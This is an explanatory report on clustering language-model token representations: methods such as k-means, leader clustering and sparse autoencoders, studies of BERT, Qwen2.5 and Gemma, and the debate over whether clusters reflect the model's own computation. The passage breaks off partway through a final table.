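# Clustering token representations in language models: what the clusters capture and what they show about internal function

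## How token representations are clustered

Clustering token representations is a way to study what happens inside a language model, a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. For each token, or piece of text, the model computes long lists of numbers called vectors. A researcher collects a large sample of these vectors, groups those that are close together, and names each group after reading the passages its vectors came from. One group may come from the word "in" across many sentences, and another from passages about films. The researcher does not need to decide beforehand what to look for.

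*Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (Thompson, 2020) used k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to group the vectors of individual words in context. The resulting groups resembled the output of a topic model, a statistical tool that sorts the words of a text collection into themes. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) worked at a much larger scale, fitting up to 32,000 groups to 100 million vectors from a single layer of a model.

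### What a model computes for each token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Later work has adopted the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

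A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between positions: a head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the model's neurons. If x is the vector that enters the layer at some position, then, leaving aside a rescaling step before each part,

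x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations. For clustering, the main consequence is that a vector partway up the stack mixes information about the token at that position, about the text before it, and about what is likely to follow.

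Attention also gives the same word a different vector in each context. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) gives the example of "handle", which can be a noun or a verb. Its starting vector is always the same. After "she turned the", the attention heads add information from the verb "turned" and the article "the". After "they can", they add different information, so the two vectors are no longer the same. In GPT-type models, only earlier tokens contribute. BERT, the older model whose representations Berger and many others clustered, also uses later words in the sentence.

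### Choosing and preparing the vectors

The researcher first chooses a corpus, which limits the clusters that can appear. Berger's demonstration used sentences from a single book on Scottish cathedrals and abbeys, and a test user found groups of words for religion and for parts of buildings. A corpus without computer code will not produce a cluster for import statements, even if the model can process them.

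The next choice is which layer to take the vectors from. In the earliest layers, a vector still depends mostly on the token itself. Shafran and colleagues used layers at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, used the last layer because earlier work had found that its representations align most closely with the model's task.

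The choice of token positions affects what the clusters capture. Taking every position lets common words dominate the sample, so some researchers filter it. The clustering baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) drops words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word. Others take one vector per text, usually at the final token, but these vectors may not group by the text's content. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, used multiple-choice questions to compare school and university subjects. In a pilot that included the answer options, the final-token vectors grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by the content of the question. The team then removed the options and averaged over all the tokens of the question.

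Many researchers centre the vectors by subtracting the average vector from each, and some also normalise them by dividing each by its length. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explains that residual-stream vectors share a large common offset from the origin, so the angle between any two is small and is a poor measure of how they differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Centring alone doesn't affect k-means, because it shifts all points equally and preserves the distances between them. It does make a difference if the vectors are then normalised. The squared distance between vectors of length one equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so k-means then groups the vectors by direction and ignores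 their original length.

The last, optional preparatory step is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the centred vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping the first m directions retains as much variance as any m-dimensional linear projection can. If the variances along four successive directions are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two keep 90% of the total. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which trained classifiers on the vectors rather than clustering them, used PCA to reduce its representations to 64 dimensions, based on the common view that representations lie near a low-dimensional surface and so a few components capture most of the variation relevant to a task. The reduction also makes distances faster to compute, but a direction with little variance may still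 matter to the model's output.

### k-means

K-means takes a number k that the researcher has fixed and looks for k centroids that make the total squared distance small:

J = ‖x₁ − c(x₁)‖² + ‖x₂ − c(x₂)‖² + … + ‖xₙ − c(xₙ)‖²

Here c(x) is the centroid of the cluster that contains x. From some set of starting centres, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
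2. Move every centre to the average of the vectors now assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J. Reassigning a vector to a nearer centre shortens its distance, and a cluster's average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to its members. The algorithm stops when no vector changes cluster.

A run on six numbers (1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12) with k = 2 and the poorly chosen starting centres 1 and 2 looks like this:

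| Step | Centres | Cluster A | Cluster B | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 | 246 |
| Average | 1 and 7.6 | 1 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 | 89.2 |
| Assign | 1 and 7.6 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 41.68 |
| Average | 2 and 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 4 |

In the third row, the point 2 moves to the cluster centred at 1 because that centre is 1 away, while the centre at 7.6 is 5.6 away. Assigning the points again changes nothing, so the run ends with the division most people would draw by eye.

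With k = 3, the result on the same data depends on the starting centres. Starting from 1, 2 and 3 gives the clusters {1}, {2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}, while starting from 10, 11 and 12 gives {1, 2, 3}, {10, 11} and {12}. Both have J = 2.5, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either. In other cases, a run can stop at a division that is worse than another one. Berger therefore ran k-means from several starting points and kept the result with the lowest J.

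Minimizing J cannot determine the number of clusters, k, because the lowest attainable J falls as k rises, here from 4 to 2.5 and eventually to zero when each point has its own cluster. Researchers often choose k to make the clusters easy to read, which leaves open whether any value of k matches real divisions in the data. Berger used 50. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used 1,000 for each layer, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. Shafran and colleagues tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000, and found that larger values gave fewer broad groups, which cover a theme, and more narrow ones, which hold a single word or pattern. The shift was strong in Gemma-2-2B, but in Llama-3.1-8B most groups stayed broad even at 32,000.

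Finally, the researcher reads a sample of contexts from each cluster, looks for what they share and writes a label. Language models now do much of this work. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 25 contexts per group and checked its annotations against those of graduate students in language processing. These contexts were highly probable under the fitted group, so the labels describe typical members better than those at the edges. Annotators could answer that there was no pattern, but the students and the model rarely did.

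### Other ways of grouping

*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that k-means works best when clusters are roughly spherical and similar in size. Several other algorithms relax these conditions or do not require the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance.

- Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until it reaches a chosen number or a distance limit.
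- A Gaussian mixture describes the data as k bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread, and gives every vector a probability of belonging to each cloud.
- HDBSCAN looks for regions where vectors lie densely, at many levels of density, and leaves vectors in sparse regions without a cluster.
- Leader clustering goes through the vectors once and either adds each one to the cluster of the nearest existing "leader", if that lies within a set distance, or makes it a new leader.

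Computing time and memory determine many of these choices. Agglomerative clustering compares pairs of vectors, and 200,000 vectors make about 20 billion pairs. In tests by Yu and colleagues on vectors of 2,048 dimensions, it took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000, and failed beyond that. K-means clustered 500,000 in about seven minutes. Shafran and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture that restricts the spread of each cluster to a few directions (ten, in their case) plus noise, and took its starting centres from k-means.

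Rumbelow used leader clustering and fixed each leader as a vector that the model had actually produced, because the model may never produce the average of several vectors. In Rumbelow's trials, letting the leaders drift towards the average of their members also tended to create a few huge clusters that contained most of the data. The drawback of leader clustering is that the result depends on the order in which the vectors arrive.

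The main alternative to all of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary can have more entries than the representation has dimensions (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Training penalises the squared difference between the representation and its reconstruction. To limit how many directions are used for each input, it also either penalises the size of the coefficients or keeps only the K largest.

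Rumbelow gives an example of how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ from clustering. Suppose the vector at a colour word has a strong component for the colour and a weaker one for the language of the sentence. An SAE is meant to find two active directions, one for "red" and one for "French". Coarse clustering groups French and English words for red together, and finer clustering splits them into two clusters. No setting produces a cluster for "French" alone, because the stronger colour component always separates the vectors before the weaker language component does.

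### Context types, functional modules and interventions

A context type is a kind of situation in a text that a researcher thinks the model distinguishes, such as being inside a Java import path. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) discusses two others in the small model Pythia-14M: sentence endings usually followed by a capitalised word, and sentence endings usually followed by a new line. Context types are features of the text, and a cluster may or may not correspond to one.

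A functional module is a set of model parts that does a particular job, so that damaging it harms that job and leaves others largely intact. Researchers test whether a set of parts is a module by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution during a run, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average, and measure what the model then does worse. In activation patching, they replace a representation with another vector, often one from a run on a different prompt, and observe how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching in an MLP output from a second prompt changes the predicted word from "Italy" to "France".

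Both techniques have known weaknesses. A zero or noisy vector can put the model in a state that never arises in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the damage, which hides the role of the part being studied.

For each language, Armstrong and colleagues selected the 2% of MLP neurons whose activity was most concentrated on that language. They set those neurons to zero and subtracted the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. Zeroing the Chinese neurons raised Mistral-7B's prediction loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and by 0.013 nats on English text.

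*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports modules for different kinds of task, based on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Disrupting the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task cut accuracy on other tasks of the same kind by 25.9% on average, and on tasks of a different kind by 2.5%. Both teams selected neurons and then damaged them, rather than clustering token representations. A claim about modules requires that type of evidence.

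### Four claims that a clustering result may support

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three stages: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Clustering decomposes the vectors, though not necessarily the network, and naming the clusters describes them. How much validation is needed depends on which of four claims the researcher wants to make.

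| Claim | What would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors form groups | Gaps or dense regions that are absent from a null baseline, the same analysis on data without the claimed structure | The algorithm has cut a continuous spread into k pieces |
| The groups match a human category | Agreement with labels that someone assigned independently | The label fits the sampled contexts but not the rest of the cluster |
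| The model uses the grouping | Interventions on the representation that change the output as the grouping predicts | The distinction is present in the vectors but later layers do not act on it |
| Different groups use different parts of the model | Ablations that harm one group and spare the others | The same heads and neurons process all the groups |

The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A model could use a grouping that people have no name for, in which case the third claim holds and the second does not. It could also use a human category that varies smoothly, without separate groups.

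The gap between the second claim and the fourth is the best documented. In Armstrong and colleagues' work on academic subjects, a simple classifier could tell from the models' activations which of four subject areas a question came from, with over 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject area, and silencing the most selective neurons did not impair the models in a clear pattern by subject. Han and colleagues did find separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, but they selected neurons by estimated effect on the answer rather than level of activity, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

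Researchers disagree about how much clusters show about a model's internal function. Some think the clusters are the model's own categories, which it learned in training because they help with prediction. Others think clusters describe how the activations are distributed but leave open what the model computes with them. A third group thinks distance between activations is the wrong measure, and that researchers should group tokens by their effect on the model, as *Towards Spectroscopy* aims to do.

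## The view that clusters are the model's own categories

K-means receives no information about grammar, topics or programming languages, yet it can return one cluster of place names and another of verbs. Those who see clusters as the model's own categories conclude that the vectors were already grouped this way and that the model learned the grouping in training.

Supporters of this view expect training to produce such categories because it changes a language model only in ways that improve its predictions. The texts "the bridge was built" and "the church was founded" have similar likely continuations, such as "in" or "by". If the model gives both contexts similar vectors, it can use the same weights to make both predictions, and training on one context also helps with the other.

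Part of this argument is simple arithmetic. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the model multiplies its last vector h by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores for two contexts therefore differ by

Wh₁ − Wh₂ = W(h₁ − h₂)

If the two vectors are close, this difference is small and the predictions are similar. But two distant vectors can also lead to nearly the same prediction if W shrinks the difference between them. Experiments are needed to determine whether training brings contexts with similar continuations together.

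*Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a forum post, presents clustering as an alternative to breaking activations down into features. It examines a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. For one sum, it finds the other sums whose activations were nearest at a given stage. The post identifies separate steps for adding the right digits and for handling the carry from what these neighbours had in common.

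### Elman's recurrent network

The classic experiment is much older than the transformer. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word. The network reads one word at a time, and its hidden layer, a list of 150 numbers, depends on the current word and on a copy of the hidden layer from the previous step:

hₜ = f(Axₜ + Bhₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the code for the current word, A and B are matrices of learned weights, and f maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. An output layer turns hₜ into a prediction.

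Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The program filled in templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", but the network had no access to these classes. It received each word as a string of 30 zeros and a single 1, with the 1 in a different position for each word, so all words were equally different. After six passes through the text, the network's outputs were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916.

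Elman then froze the weights, recorded the hidden-layer vector at each of the 27,354 words in the text, averaged the vectors for each word, and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. The resulting tree had one large branch for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs were grouped by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans, large animals and small animals. Foods and breakable objects had their own branches.

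Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. The network had never adjusted its weights for the code of "zog", so the word's position must have come from the surrounding words.

A footnote in the paper reports an objection from Tony Plate. The hidden layer depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words. Averaging over all the contexts of a word could therefore group words of the same class even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering the individual vectors without averaging. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of one word landed in the branch of another. The tree therefore did not depend on averaging, but how much of it came from learning remains unclear.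 Testing that would require clustering the hidden states of the same network before training.

The individual vectors also formed groups within each word. Vectors for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those for "boy" at the end, and "girl" had the same pattern. These groups are early examples of context types.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can develop word classes from prediction alone, but the artificial language made this easy. A word's class determined which words could come next, so grouping by class and grouping by expected continuation produced the same groups. Ordinary text has many other regularities that could organise the vectors.

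### Latent concepts in BERT and later models

Since 2022, an overlapping group of researchers has applied the same idea to transformers, calling the clusters "latent concepts". For *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi and colleagues ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT and kept about 210,000 tokens, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. They used agglomerative clustering with Ward's rule, which at each step merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between points and their cluster centroids.

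Three annotators read 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. Some clusters made finer distinctions than the usual linguistic categories. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate but neighbouring clusters, whereas a standard part-of-speech scheme gives both the same tag. Another cluster contained "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "granny", even where the sentence did not indicate the person's sex. A researcher testing for a fixed list of grammatical categories would have missed this association, and one of the main attractions of clustering is that it can reveal such unexpected patterns.

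The annotators could accept any relation they saw, so a stricter test is to compare clusters with categories defined in advance. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same tag. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied this test to seven models, using categories such as letter sequences, capitalisation, parts of speech, and groups from the dictionary database WordNet. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, raised the threshold to 95% and switched to k-means to handle more data.

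| Work | Model and layer | Categories | Clusters that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* | BERT, last layer | Detailed parts of speech | 30% |
| *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* | BERT, last layer | Nine broad parts of speech | 50% |
| Sajjad and colleagues | Seven models, all layers | Any category in the collection | 43.6% (XLNet) to 72.4% (XLM-R) |
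| Hawasly and colleagues | BERT after extra training to tag parts of speech, last layer | Parts of speech | 68.3% |
| Hawasly and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, layer 20 | Parts of speech | 27.5% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the thresholds, categories and data differ. A high figure does not necessarily mean that a model has learned more grammar. XLM-R and the other multilingual model had the highest matches, but many of their clusters were groups of tokens that shared a string of letters. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to these models splitting words into many small fragments. Such clusters were most common in the lower layers, while parts of speech matched better in the upper ones. Both 2022 papers also used classifiers built on BERT to assign the grammatical tags, so the tags were not entirely independent of the models under study.

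Sajjad and colleagues also examined the clusters that matched none of the human categories. One contained countries and related adjectives, and another contained several forms of verbs with similar meanings. A combination of three existing categories could describe most of the unmatched clusters, and the team regards some as new concepts that the model has learned. They may be right, but if a match shows that the model has learned a human category and a mismatch shows that it has invented its own, no result of the comparison can count against the view that clusters are the model's own categories.

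Hawasly and colleagues gave BERT extra training on part-of-speech tagging so that they could compare clustering algorithms against known categories. They scored each algorithm by averaging the share of clusters that match some category and the share of categories that at least one cluster matches. For k-means on the full 906,000 tokens, these shares were 68.3% and 75.5%, for a score of 0.72. Agglomerative clustering, which was limited to 245,000 tokens because of memory limits, scored 0.54.

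Part of the gap came from the clustering algorithm. On the same 245,000 tokens, 60.2% of the k-means clusters matched a category, compared with 47.8% of the agglomerative ones. The model and its vectors were identical in both cases, so at least some of the boundaries must come from the algorithm, which is a problem for the strongest form of the view.

The low figure for Llama-2-7B, a GPT-type model from 2023, suggests that the results for BERT do not apply directly to the kind of model now in general use. However, the Llama-2 clusters together covered 55.6% of the parts of speech. Removing rare and very common words, as earlier studies had done to save memory, reduced coverage to 28.9%.

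### From matching categories to changing predictions

Later work in this line uses latent concepts to explain individual predictions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) kept the agglomerative procedure but also clustered the special token from which a BERT-type model classifies a whole text. Yu and colleagues then replaced the clustering step with a small network that learns the groups. An encoder maps each vector h to a point z, the nearest of a fixed set of code vectors e replaces z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from e. Training minimises

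‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term makes the codes preserve information about the original vectors, and the second keeps each encoded point close to its code. Without the encoder and decoder, the first term would be the quantity that k-means minimises. All tokens that share a code form one concept, and the average v of their encoded vectors represents it.

Instead of comparing concepts with human categories, Yu and colleagues tested whether they mattered to the model's answer. The models classified film reviews, online comments and news articles. For each text, the team took the vector from which the model gives its answer, found its concept, and removed the part of the vector that points along v:

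h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

They then measured the change in the model's confidence. Across three models and three datasets, the new method produced the largest change in six of nine cases. Its advantage was clearest in GPT-type models. On film reviews, for example, the average change in Llama-2 was 0.060 with the new method's learned codes, 0.041 with agglomerative clustering and 0.023 with k-means. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, all three methods gave changes of about 0.49.

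Removing a cluster's average vector goes further than matching clusters to labels, because it intervenes on the model. But it tests the effect of a direction, not whether the model uses the cluster as a group. The vectors come from the last layer, just before the answer, where texts with the same predicted answer are likely to lie close together. The average of such a group will tend to point towards that answer, so removing it should reduce the model's confidence whether or not the model treats the group as a unit.

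### Splitting the activations of Qwen2.5

A 2026 experiment returns to Elman's question with a modern chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment used the first 512 tokens of long documents from the Pile, a large public text collection. It recorded the residual stream at layer 20, which gave nearly 25 million vectors. A random million of these were centred and normalised, then used to fit the clusters. K-means with k = 64 produced the initial clusters, and five rounds of splitting every cluster in two brought the total to 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048.

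Many of the clusters were easy to interpret. The first level had clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and biomedical terms. The noun cluster divided into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. At the finest level, the word "in" had separate clusters for use after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence. Not every split made sense. The first division of the verb cluster left "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

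To measure readability, the author gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 short passages with one token marked in each. One set held the 20 passages closest to the centroid of a single cluster. The other was a decoy, with one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to pick the real set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 500 trials, it was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for SAE features. Accuracy was already close to its maximum with only 64 clusters.

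The paper notes that the cluster examples were selected much more strictly than the SAE examples. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate passages, so its top 20 were the best 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 features and a smaller sample of text, which left about 39 candidates per feature. Each feature's top 20 therefore included about half of all the passages in which it was active, many of them only weakly. Weakly activating passages are often hard to interpret, so the 18-point gap may be due more to the sampling than to the two methods.

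The decoy test is also easy to pass when the passages closest to a centroid all have the same marked word, because the judge can then identify the real set without understanding the context. The test shows that a cluster's most typical members are more alike than a random mixture, but not that the cluster is one of the model's own categories. The paper leaves open whether clusters from an untrained model would look just as readable.

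The second part of the experiment used activation patching. At the last token of a prompt, the author replaced the vector h with one that pointed in the direction of a cluster's centroid but kept the original distance from the overall average μ:

h′ = μ + ‖h − μ‖ · c/‖c‖

where c is the centroid of the centred vectors. The author made this change once and let the model continue writing.

In the first example, the prompt ended with "import java", and the unpatched model continued with ".io.InputStream" and then more packages from the java family. Patching in the centroid of a cluster that consisted mostly of the token "org" in Java import paths made the model continue as if the prompt had ended in "org". It wrote ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier" and went on to import "org.junit.Test". In the second example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was". Patching in the centroid of a cluster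 of full stops at the ends of sentences made the model continue with a capital letter, as if a new sentence had begun.

These examples answer the objection that later layers might be unable to use a centroid because it averages many vectors. The model continued sensibly from the centroid in both cases. But there are only two examples and no reported success rate. The patch also replaces all the information at that position, including the identity of the current token. A vector from any single "org" in an import path would probably have had the same effect as the centroid. The result supports the claim that this region of the space represents "org" in the model, but not that the model separates categories at the k-means boundaries.

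### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow developed the most extensive recent version of the approach, Exemplar Partitioning, which uses the leader clustering described earlier. *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts the method with SAEs, which must reconstruct each activation and use few parts to do so. Both requirements make sense for taking activations apart, but a researcher who wants to find structure, retrieve typical examples or compare layers may need neither. Rumbelow calls the leaders exemplars, and each one defines a region. The distance threshold is a chosen percentile of the pairwise distances in a sample of centred and normalised activations. At the first percentile, 1% of the sampled pairs are closer than the threshold. The run stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

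The number of regions depends largely on the threshold. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, a threshold at the tenth percentile gave 203 regions, and one at the first percentile gave 20,295. The number also depends on the data. With a single threshold at layer 20, conversations fell into 89 regions, mathematics problems into 54 and computer code into 42. Rumbelow suggests that such counts may measure how many distinct regions a model uses for a domain.

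If regions are the model's own categories, they should reappear when the same data arrive in a different order. Rumbelow built dictionaries from five shuffled streams at each of three thresholds and paired up the regions whose averages were most similar. A region's stability is the average cosine with its partners in the other dictionaries. A single dictionary turned out to contain enough information to predict which regions would be stable, using the quantity

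D = log₁₀(n·c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the length of their average, which is 1 if all members point the same way and smaller if they spread out. For instance, 1,000 members with c = 0.5 give a D of 2.4, while 100 members with c = 0.9 give 1.9. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68. The top fifth of regions by D had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their partners, and the bottom fifth had 0.59 to 0.62.

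A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.6 to about 53 degrees, so even the most stable regions move noticeably between runs. Rumbelow recommends setting the unstable regions aside and accepts that the instability may be impossible to remove where activations are spread evenly. The boundaries there depend on which activation came first, so it is hard to see them as the model's own.

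The regions retain a lot of information. Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations. Rumbelow also compared the tokens that scored highest on each region's direction with those that scored highest on each SAE feature. Even at the threshold with the best agreement, only about one region in five had a strong match. The two methods therefore cannot both be giving a complete list of the model's categories, though neither has to be wrong.

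### Concept detection on AxBench

The strongest numerical result for Exemplar Partitioning comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well a method detects a named concept in a text. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person", each with 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. Rumbelow scored a text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens and a region's average, chose the region that worked best on the training texts, then applied it to the test texts. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 for guessing).

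| Method | Use of labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | Chooses a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier on word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE, 16,384 features | Chooses a feature | 0.911 |

The comparison with the SAE is reasonably fair, since both methods build their dictionaries without labels and use the same rule to choose from them. Exemplar Partitioning did better, with fewer candidates and about a thousandth of the training tokens. But its score depends on using each region's average. The same dictionary scored only 0.832 with the exemplars themselves, which have the advantage of being real activations.

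The bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text, ignores their order and uses nothing from inside the language model, yet it scores within 0.006 of Exemplar Partitioning. Vocabulary alone must therefore be enough to detect most of the concepts. A region can score well by responding to words associated with debugging or biography, without corresponding to any category that the model uses. However, the classifier was trained on labels and the regions formed without any, so it is still a real finding that they follow such differences so well.

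The scores for coarser dictionaries support the same conclusion. With only 226 regions, Rumbelow still obtained a score of 0.889. Since each of the 500 concepts needs a region, many must have shared one with another concept. A region that detects two or more different concepts can't be the model's category for each of them. It more likely covers broad vocabulary or subject matter that is common in texts with those concepts and rare in texts without them.

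## The view that clusters describe the activations and not the computation

K-means uses only the vectors from one layer. The weights of the later layers determine what the model does with those vectors, but they do not appear in J, the quantity that k-means minimises. Two models with the same lower layers but different upper layers would produce the same vectors at the last shared layer, and so the same clusters, even if a difference between those vectors affected the output of only one model.

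*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a general argument about this gap. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's vectors, for instance by letting someone record them in as few bits as possible, from features of the model, which are the variables the model uses in its calculations. To identify features of the model, the post suggests drawing the whole model as a graph, with features as nodes and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, and choosing the features that make the graph simplest.

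*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) similarly points out that one layer can separate two kinds of input along a direction in activation space, and a later layer can then map both to exactly the same output.

Training probably limits how much the features present in a model's activations differ from the features its computation uses, because structure learned for prediction is likely to have some use. But training probably does little to remove structure that does no harm.

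The Apollo Research post is mainly about SAEs and PCA. This report infers from how k-means works that the post's cases also apply to it. K-means and SAEs are closely related. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) points out that k-means is equivalent to a very restricted autoencoder. Its code has a 1 for the vector's cluster and a 0 for every other cluster, its decoder returns the centroid, and its reconstruction error is J. An SAE allows several entries to be active at once, with different strengths.

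### Structure that comes from the data

Apollo Research imagines a model that receives two numbers and computes some function of them. In the data, the pairs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still follow a version of the curve because they are a transformation of the inputs, so a researcher who found the curve might wrongly think the model had learned it.

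This problem applies fully to k-means. Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the model computes only x + y. With k = 4, the best clustering divides the circle into four equal arcs. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a quarter of the circle apart, so they fall into different clusters wherever the arcs begin, even though the model outputs 1 for both.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) shows this effect in a real network. It compared SAEs trained on the forecasting network GraphCast with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. Even the random copy gave features with daily and seasonal peaks, because the atmospheric data vary that way. The trained network's features were more strongly correlated with atmospheric phenomena, so the comparison helped show what training had added. Peng and colleagues still list distinguishing computation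 from data structure as an open problem. They propose that an explanation should also predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of data, chosen so that the supposed mechanism still works but simpler shortcuts fail.

### Divisions finer or coarser than the model's

Even when the model uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently than the researcher does. In Apollo Research's example, an SAE covers a curve in ten dimensions with 500 features, each active on a short segment. The model uses 100 directions, which are coarse along most of the curve and very fine in a few stretches that matter for its task. The activations alone don't show where those stretches are.

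There may be no best set of directions to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports training an SAE with ten features on artificial data from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, and no choice of directions was more natural than another. The same is true of k-means on the circle above, because rotating all four cuts together leaves J unchanged.

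K-means has almost the same problem. It places centroids to reduce squared distance, so regions with many tokens or a wide spread get more of them. It may give twenty clusters to a common context in which small differences don't affect the prediction, and only one to a rare context in which they do. Raising k adds detail, but not necessarily in the contexts where small differences affect the prediction.

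In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs of different sizes to study the effect of dictionary size. Their SAEs for the small model GPT-2 had from 768 to 98,304 features. Larger SAEs contained some information that smaller ones lacked, but also finer or combined versions of features that the smaller ones already had. The team concluded that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a complete list of basic features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task, which also seems right for k, the number of clusters.

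### By-products of a calculation

Apollo Research also considers an MLP with ten neurons that approximates x². Later layers receive only one weighted sum of the ten neurons, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. PCA or an SAE would find directions that describe how the neurons vary, and probably none of them would be the one for x².

To see what k-means would do in a smaller calculation, suppose one neuron computes x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for −x. The layer adds their outputs, which gives the absolute value of x.

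| Input | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
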